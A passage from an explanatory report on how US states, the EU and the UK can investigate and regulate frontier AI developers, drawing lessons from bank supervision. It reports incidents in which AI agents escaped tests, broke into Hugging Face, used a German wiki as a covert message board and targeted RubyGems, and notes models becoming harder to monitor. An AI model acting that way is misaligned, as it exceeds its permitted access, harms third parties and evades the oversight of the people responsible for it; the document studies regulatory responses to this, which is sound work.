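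Every state has a consumer-protection law, and most, like the FTC Act, ban deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, eight states sued OpenAI under these laws. Seven of them (West Virginia, Iowa, Nebraska, Kansas, Arkansas, Montana and Idaho) have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eighth is Arizona. Florida had already sued OpenAI on its own in June.

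The states coordinated but filed separate cases against OpenAI in their own courts, so eight judges could rule differently. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing and of creating agents that hacked other companies. Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which will be hard to prove in a consumer case.

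OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and would keep improving them. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the allegations may all predate that version. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

The claims about children are easier because they concern people who used the product. The claims about escaped agents raise the same problem for the states as for the FTC, which is that Hugging Face was not harmed as a ChatGPT customer. The states could avoid this problem by arguing that OpenAI deceived its customers about how carefully it tests models.

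That argument could also let states obtain evidence. If a state's case survives OpenAI's early objections, the state can demand relevant documents and question staff under oath. It could then see internal test records that SB 53 does not require companies to submit, although a judge may keep the most sensitive ones secret.

Penalties under state consumer laws can be much larger than those in the new AI laws. Iowa's law allows up to $40,000 per violation, and the state can seek penalties for a first violation, while the FTC usually has to wait until a company breaks an earlier order. If a court counted 1,000 misled users as 1,000 violations, the maximum would be $40 million. These cases can also lead to product changes. Fortune reports that in August Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state.

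### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a statute, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Some coverage, including StateScoop's, describes the order as a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but a president can't cancel a state statute by order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal pre-emption effort since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State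 AI* (2026).

The most serious attempt in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would override state laws related to AI development for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

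A bill like this would almost certainly suspend most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The October lawsuits would have a better chance of surviving, because they rely on general consumer laws that also apply to other businesses, such as car dealers.

California and New York can also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict, though only New York would still require a copy of each report. The Super Intelligence Force's October demand probably wouldn't qualify because it doesn't define an incident, but the reporting system the Force is building might.

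StateScoop reports that the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in mid-November. From January, any pre-emption bill will have to pass a Democratic-controlled Congress and get Trump's signature.

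## What can the European Union and the United Kingdom demand?

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained broader powers over AI developers than any American agency has. Under a law written for AI, it can demand a developer's documents, test its models and order a model off the European market, without first showing that a consumer was misled. Britain has a well-regarded government laboratory for testing frontier models, but no law requires developers to submit their models to it.

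The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has powers over any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including American companies. Article 55 of the AI Act gives companies whose models carry systemic risk extra duties to test the models, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

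### From a question to a recall

The mildest power is to request information. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask developers for the technical documents they must already keep, and for anything else it needs to check whether they are complying. A request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. A company can let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.

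Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple request" for information, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer. If the Commission issues a binding decision instead, the company must answer. The AI Act seems to work similarly in practice, though Article 91 mentions only requests. A developer that doesn't reply gets a second request and risks a fine for silence only then, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. So a developer can probably ignore the first request without being punished, but it risks punishment if it gives a misleading answer to that request.

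If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules also covered model weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission has since adopted a regulation on these procedures, published on EUR-Lex.

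Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for a recall. A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would surely expect strong evidence.

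A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often avoid a formal finding against them by promising to change their behaviour.

A recall would work well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off European access. It would be much less effective for an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded a copy can keep running it.

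Article 94 gives developers procedural rights by applying an older EU law on product checks. The Commission must give exact reasons for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Anthropic had much less protection when the Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June.

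Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover.

The maximum fine is based on the company's revenue in the preceding financial year. If that revenue doubles every year and the Commission takes a year longer to decide, the maximum fine doubles too.

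The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks the Act's main rules, misleads the Commission, refuses access to a model or ignores a corrective measure. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the Act uses that figure for companies that mislead national authorities.) Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

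### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them. Others had not, because officials had been in close contact with them for months. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, and the Commission has not published how many companies got safety questions or how long they had to reply.

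Euractiv's report also gives a figure of more than 30 companies, but that figure refers to a separate set of questions about copyright, not to safety inquiries.

The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler added that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

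The August questions were about general practices, but in October the AI Office asked about the summer's incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

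The Commission was still pressing both companies in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It isn't clear whether these were new formal requests or a fuller description of the October questions.

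On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Even if the Commission opens cases soon, it may take a long time to finish them. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but fined no companies in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

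Fining American companies also carries political risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of severe consequences.

### Does the law cover a laboratory test?

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue in their defence that their agents escaped during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research before release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the breach.

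But OpenAI was also testing a model that it did release, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model took part in the breach and was available in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance, the trade group for small technology firms, pointed out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. OpenAI has duties under the AI Act for that model. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, therefore treats the breach as reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

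Herbosch has the better argument, but it leads to an awkward result. If OpenAI had run the same test with only its unreleased model, the damage to Hugging Face could have been identical, and OpenAI might have had no duty to tell the Commission.

The exemption restricts regulators less when they request information than when they issue orders. Article 91 lets them request any information necessary to check a developer's compliance, and how OpenAI monitors agents during tests is relevant to whether it controls the risks of the models it sells. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and a court might accept that theory.

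A court seems much less likely to let the Commission halt an experiment in California on a model that nobody in Europe can use. So even with the Commission's new powers, an official in Brussels who saw an alert like the one on 27 June would have trouble stopping the test.

### How the Commission found out

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach before telling the public. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). But on 31 July, senior Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them privately about their incidents before these became public (Foo 2026, Reuters).

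The officials are the better source because they work for the body that would have received the notice. Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the AI Office. Benifei sits in the Parliament, which had no particular right to the notice, and he may have been describing how he found out. But the Commission hasn't said how long before publication the companies got in touch, and the officials' account is consistent with either an hour's notice or a week's.

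Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The code sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. No deadline clearly applies when an agent does something alarming that causes no measurable harm.

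OpenAI's takeover of the German wiki, which its agents had used as a message board, is one such case. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report on it from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), but wouldn't say when the company filed it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, but this looks like a mistake.

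Euractiv's reporting on RubyGems, an online library of software, was better supported. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the site in May, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

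Like the laws in California and New York, the AI Act leaves the company to decide first whether an incident is serious enough to report.

### Can the AI Office check what it is told?

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

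The Commission's funding is also fairly limited. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help testing models for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, although it doesn't have to supervise anyone.

Thirty-eight people can ask good questions and read the replies, but they can't read millions of test transcripts. They would have to rely on the developer's search or run their own with AI tools.

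The office can also draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation. Mätzler reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

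EU law now protects people who report breaches of the AI Act whether or not they work on safety, which is broader protection than California's AI law gives. But many engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, where an EU directive would do little to stop an employer from sacking them.

Before August, the Commission also had to rely on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Landauro (2026) reported in *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* in May that OpenAI had offered access to its new model, while the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times but had not yet discussed access. Article 92 now gives officials a legal way to obtain access if a company refuses.

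Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained about weak verification in an open letter in November. According to Uuk's newsletter, they argued that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about things like computing use and test results. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

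EU oversight relies on what developers report about themselves. A developer that trains a model above the EU's computing threshold must notify the European Commission, and officials have no independent way to measure how much computing it used. Developers also design, run and write up most safety tests.

The Commission had already responded to similar doubts in September, when its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that officials could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures companies planned to take.

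WSGR Data Advisor reports that the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail. For a small team, this is a sensible way to clear up misunderstandings, but talking to a company doesn't verify its claims. An evaluation under Article 92 could, but by early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

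### Britain's voluntary laboratory

The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests frontier models for abilities such as hacking and helping to make weapons. It is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model. Developers have mostly cooperated, presumably because expert testing is useful to them and refusing looks bad. But when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the institute couldn't compel it to provide the model.

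Two other British regulators can compel answers, but on narrower subjects. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, and the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law.

| | AI Security Institute | Ofcom | Information Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Illegal content and harm to children online | Use of personal data |
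| Can compel answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can inspect a company's systems | Only by agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | None | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Ofcom has broad powers to gather evidence under the Online Safety Act. It can interview staff, enter premises, make a company pay for an outside expert's report, and watch remotely while the company demonstrates how its algorithms work. Prosecutors can charge a senior manager whose company fails to provide information. If the Act covered escaped AI agents, British investigators would have most of the powers they could want.

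However, the Act was designed for services where people share content or search the web. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualized images that people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Ofcom could investigate X because the images were spreading on a social network, but it said it lacked the legal power to investigate how the separate Grok service created them. In February, the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

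The Information Commissioner can investigate any company that handles personal data, and opened a separate inquiry into X and xAI that month. If one of the 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted online had shown somebody in Leeds, the Commissioner could have demanded the records, inspected the systems involved and potentially fined OpenAI. If the agents had broken into a British company and copied only its source code, neither regulator would have had an obvious reason to get involved. The police could have investigated, but British hacking law, like American law, generally requires intent.

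Labour won the 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. A bill was in preparation that December, according to *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, by Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024). They wanted it to cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. Otherwise, they thought Britain should rely, where possible, on credible assurances from foreign regulators. They also proposed making the institute more independent of ministers, but left open whether a new regulator or existing ones should enforce the law.

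Two years later, Britain still has no such law. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to win agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents.

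Burnham has a reasonable argument for waiting. Most frontier developers are American, and if British law were much stricter than everyone else's, they could release their models elsewhere first. But an international statement of principles would not require Anthropic to give the institute a model. Parliament could pass a short law letting the institute test models on sale in Britain and making developers report serious incidents, while ministers negotiate the wider agreement.

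## What does financial regulation teach?

American governments have examined banks for almost two centuries, long enough to show what examiners catch and miss. Disclosure to investors has a shorter history, and the federal rules on it grew largely out of one investigation.

### The Pecora inquiry

In March 1932, the Senate told its banking committee to investigate the stock market, which had crashed in 1929. The committee made almost no progress for eleven months. Bankers repeatedly refused its requests for records, and witnesses dodged its questions, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*. In January 1933, the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as its chief counsel.

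The Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2025) describes how Pecora liked to walk into a bank and hand over a subpoena in person. He and his staff then waited for the documents and copied them through the night. He held hearings only after he had the evidence. Nearly two-thirds of the committee's surviving records from 1913 to 1946 come from this inquiry, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Senate Records*.

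The documents showed what bankers had known when they sold investments to the public. National City Bank, now Citibank, had sold Peruvian bonds even though a 1923 memo from its staff warned that Peru broke its promises. Kuttner (2026) recounts that Pecora made an executive read the memo aloud. The bank had also issued $50 million of stock and used the money, without telling the investors, to buy into the Cuban sugar industry, where its loans had gone bad.

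No federal law at the time made companies tell investors such things. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to register new securities and disclose the facts investors needed. A second law in 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission and a permanent system of public reports. James Landis, who drafted much of this legislation, said, "We built completely on his work." The 1933 Act requires Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026.

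Kuttner, who co-founded the liberal magazine *The American Prospect*, contrasts Pecora with the panel that Congress set up in 2008 to oversee its bank bailout. That panel had no subpoena power. Its deputy chair, Damon Silvers, believed that Citigroup and the Treasury were lying about the bank's solvency, but the panel had no way to prove it. The contrast is a good argument for compulsory powers, though Pecora also benefited from holding his hearings while thousands of banks were failing and a new president wanted reform.

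Vivid cases can also mislead legislators. Congress drew on Pecora's findings when it separated ordinary banks from investment banks in 1933. The economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan later compared bonds that the two kinds of bank had sold before the separation, and found that those from ordinary banks had defaulted less often. The disclosure rules were a safer response because they did not depend on National City being typical. An inquiry into the Hugging Face breach could similarly justify a duty to report incidents much more easily than a ban on some kind of AI research.

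### How bank supervision works

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve. Their examiners read loan files and internal risk reports and question staff at every level. In 2014, each of the Federal Reserve's dedicated teams for the largest banks had 15 to 20 people.

In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, explains why banks need examiners even though they must also obey thousands of pages of rules. He points out that an environmental agency can measure the smoke from a factory, but nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing, so the rules rely on substitutes. The main one is capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

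Banks arrange their business around the measures regulators use as substitutes for risk. An early international rule required banks to hold capital against promises to lend only if those promises lasted more than a year. Banks responded by making many promises that lasted just under a year. Examiners noticed because they could see the contracts. A developer can respond the same way to an AI law with a computing threshold, by training a model with slightly less computing power than the law specifies.

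Examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market changes. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can stop it from expanding into other businesses.

When examiners find a specific problem at a bank, they usually start with a private warning called a "matter requiring attention". It describes the problem and normally sets a timetable for fixing it. The bank writes a plan, and the examiners check its progress. If the bank is slow to act, regulators may issue a public order, fine it, or limit its growth and dividends. They can also delay a merger, which tends to make the bank act faster. Most problems don't lead to these measures, because both sides know regulators could use them.

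Regulators did not always have these intermediate steps. When Congress created the Comptroller's office in 1863, the office's main legal power was to close a bank that had broken the law. Closing a bank often hurt the local economy more than the offence did, so examiners relied on persuasion and an implied threat. Congress gave regulators the power to order banks to stop unsafe practices in 1966, and broadened their power to impose fines in 1978.

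The US government's position with AI developers in June 2026 was much like the Comptroller's in 1863. It could ask Anthropic to fix Fable's safeguards or use export controls to force the model off the market. No official could order the company to repair a particular fault by a set date and fine it for each day it was late.

Britain has a cheaper way to get experts inside a company. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a financial regulator can order an independent report by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and either approves the company's choice of reviewer or appoints one itself. The company pays for the report, and its staff and contractors must help the reviewer.

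The power to require a report from an outside reviewer would suit an AI regulator with few staff, such as New York's new office. Ofcom already has a similar power over online services. But few people can assess a frontier developer's safety work, and many of them depend on developers for access or income. The regulator would have to choose the reviewer itself for the report to be worth much.

A system for investigating AI developers would also need a rule on publishing the findings. In 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority ordered a skilled-person review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The reviewers finished in 2016, but the public saw the full report only in 2018, when a parliamentary committee published it.

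### Does supervision make banks safer?

Examiners spend the most time on banks that worry them, so closely watched banks can look worse than others, just as people who often see doctors tend to be ill. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) found a way to avoid this problem.

The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, whose boundaries officials drew at its founding a century ago. Each district's examiners concentrate on its largest banks, but a bank that is large in one district would be ordinary in another. In 2014, the largest banking company in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while New York's largest had $2.6 trillion. Two similar banks can therefore get very different amounts of attention because they are in different districts.

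Examiners' time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed this. The top banks in each district, roughly the largest five, received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and her co-authors matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts, and compared the results:

- The closely supervised banks had 15–25% fewer bad loans, as a share of all their loans.
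- Their earnings were much steadier. The usual measure of volatility was only 60% as high as at the matched banks, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020), a summary by the same researchers and a colleague.
- They were about as profitable as the matched banks, and their lending did not grow significantly more slowly.
- The differences in risk were largest during recessions, when a bank failure does the most damage.

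Hirtle and colleagues estimated that 20% more examiner time was associated with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of banks' earnings. They considered this comparable to an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital, which is a large gain in safety for the cost of some more examiners.

This is the best evidence that supervision works, but it has limits. The study left out the very largest banks because there were no comparable banks to match them with, so it provides little evidence about companies that dominate their industry as OpenAI does. The researchers could not rule out that top banks in a district face weaker competition, which might also make them safer. They worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and outsiders can't check the time records, which are confidential. Other studies do support their findings, suggesting that when supervisors close local offices, nearby banks take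 more risk and earn less.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and nearly everyone who looked into it put much of the blame on its supervisors. Within weeks, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own performance and released many of the documents it had sent the bank. Tarullo uses the review and the documents to reconstruct what happened.

Silicon Valley Bank had quadrupled in size in a few years, mostly by taking deposits from technology companies. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose very fast in 2022. It had also dropped its protection against rising rates and had no chief risk officer for most of its final year.

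The bank had 31 open warnings from examiners when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. But the examiners concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing its cash and largely overlooked how bad its position was. When the bank's own models gave worrying results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its behaviour, and the examiners did not respond quickly or firmly.

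On 8 March, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning.

Tarullo warns against reading too much into such cases, because the public doesn't hear about the banks that examiners saved, and a reasonable decision can look foolish in hindsight. Still, three of the country's 30 largest banks failed within two months, and official reviews criticized the supervision of all three.

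Hirtle's results and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank are compatible. Examiners have looked for bad loans since the nineteenth century, and closely supervised banks have fewer of them. Silicon Valley Bank failed because of an unusual combination of depositors and bonds, while its official capital figures looked fine. Supervision seems to reduce familiar risks fairly reliably, but new ones much less so. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy it for AI, because many of the worst fears about AI concern things that have never happened.

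Tarullo thinks the agencies' own management makes this weakness worse. Senior officials who want tough supervision send examiners a list of priorities. Examiners know their bosses will judge them on the list, so they work through it carefully and have little time for anything else. Many supervisors Tarullo has asked about this over the years generally answer that a bank failure is a remote possibility, whereas ignoring the boss's priorities has immediate consequences. An AI examiner whose list covered biological weapons and hacking tests would have had no reason to look for agents leaving messages on a German wiki.

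### The complaint about secret power

Margaret Tahyar, a lawyer who represents banks but was speaking for herself, told a House subcommittee that bank examiners wield "extraordinary discretion and secret power" (*Statement of Margaret E. Tahyar*, 2025). She explained that a bank can face criminal charges for showing its examination results to others, even to Congress.

Banks rarely appeal their examinations. Between 2007 and 2020, they filed 50 appeals from 111,516 FDIC examinations, or about one in 2,200. Regulators published 17 final decisions on appeals in 2024, and the banks' only win was partial. Most examinations may have been uncontroversial, but a bank that will face the same examiners the next year also has a good reason not to appeal.

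Tahyar also pointed out that in the first half of 2024, examiners rated two-thirds of large financial institutions less than satisfactory, while the Federal Reserve called the banking system strong. The low ratings were apparently due to management and controls. The examiners may have been fussing over paperwork, as the banks believe, or they may have seen problems that didn't show up in the capital figures, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Tahyar's strongest point is that outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

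Randall Guynn, testifying as the Federal Reserve's director of supervision, conceded in *Innovation* (2026) that "most of our supervision is hidden from public view". The Federal Reserve has started to publish its examiners' manuals.

Secrecy probably protects lax examiners more than harsh ones. As Tarullo notes, a bank that feels mistreated can complain to a friendly member of Congress, but the public doesn't know when an examiner misses something. Agency heads can also relax supervision without changing any rules. President Trump's appointees have told examiners to concentrate on "material financial risks", and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. The effects of these changes may not be visible until the next crisis.

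An AI supervisor would not need as much secrecy as a bank supervisor. Regulators originally kept bank examinations confidential because news of a problem could start a run, and a run can destroy even a sound bank. Customers who lose faith in OpenAI can cancel their subscriptions, but they have no deposits to withdraw. An AI supervisor could therefore publish its ratings and most of its warnings, leaving out trade secrets and anything useful to hackers.

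### The case for supervising AI developers

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes adapting financial supervision to AI. Congress or another legislature would forbid companies to train models above a computing threshold unless they accepted supervision. Officials would start by receiving regular reports on each developer's activities and test results. They could then ask for more information, read internal documents and sit in on meetings.

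At first, supervisors would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. Wills argues that this lets a government learn about a technology before it writes detailed rules, and tighten its oversight quickly if evidence of risk grows. Supervisors would also see models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

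Because officials can revoke a licence, this system does more than gather information. It needs the stronger justification that licensing requires, even if they hardly ever use that power.

Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for using supervision: no other kind of regulation could achieve the aim, the aim matters enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision is capable of achieving it.

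The incidents of 2026 partly meet the first condition. Reporting laws rely on companies to find their own incidents, and Anthropic's first search missed one. But California's reporting law is less than a year old, so it is too early to say that such laws have failed. The evidence from banking on whether supervision can work is mixed.

Wills adds that supervisors need enough technical expertise to challenge the developers, a mandate limited to the most serious risks, and very good security, since their files would attract spies and criminals.

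A more intensive version is continuous supervision, which banking and nuclear power both use. Dedicated staff follow one company for years and get to know its systems and people. They receive information daily or weekly and examine the company more closely when something looks wrong. With annual inspections, by contrast, a company can prepare, the inspector may not understand what they are looking at, and trouble can start and finish between visits. The last problem is particularly relevant to AI, because developers test models and use them internally long before any release date that an inspector might schedule a visit around.

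Dedicated, continuous supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only if there are few companies to watch and accidents could do great damage. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and the Federal Reserve's most intensive programme covers eight banking groups. Frontier AI easily meets the first condition, with about five American developers. It is harder to show that it meets the second, because that still depends on forecasts of accidents worse than those so far.

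The direct cost would be modest, however. Five teams of 20 people, at $500,000 per person including overheads, would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million per company. That is at most 2% of revenue for any developer above California's $500 million threshold, and far less for the biggest.

These teams could work inside the developers' offices, as American nuclear inspectors do at the plants, or outside them, as British bank supervisors generally do. Who picks the supervisors matters more than where they work. Anthropic compared the METR staff it admitted in October 2026 to resident bank examiners, but banks don't choose their examiners.

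### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. In the crudest version, an examiner goes easy on a bank in the hope of a well-paid job there.

The evidence for this version is weaker than many people assume. Tarullo cites a 2014 study in which David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi concluded that banks hire examiners mainly because they need people who understand new or tougher enforcement. If so, a bank with a demanding regulator may well prefer to hire an examiner who has been strict.

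The evidence is better for subtler kinds of capture. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. He found a culture of deference to the banks, and one employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Examiners who spend all day with clever, confident bankers can start to see the world as the bankers do, even if nobody is corrupt.

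Competition between regulators can also make them lenient. American banks can choose between a national and a state charter, and those that switch typically get a better rating from their new supervisor, according to research that Hirtle and colleagues cite. Some of those banks may have been improving anyway, but a regulator has an obvious reason to be lenient when banks can leave for another one.

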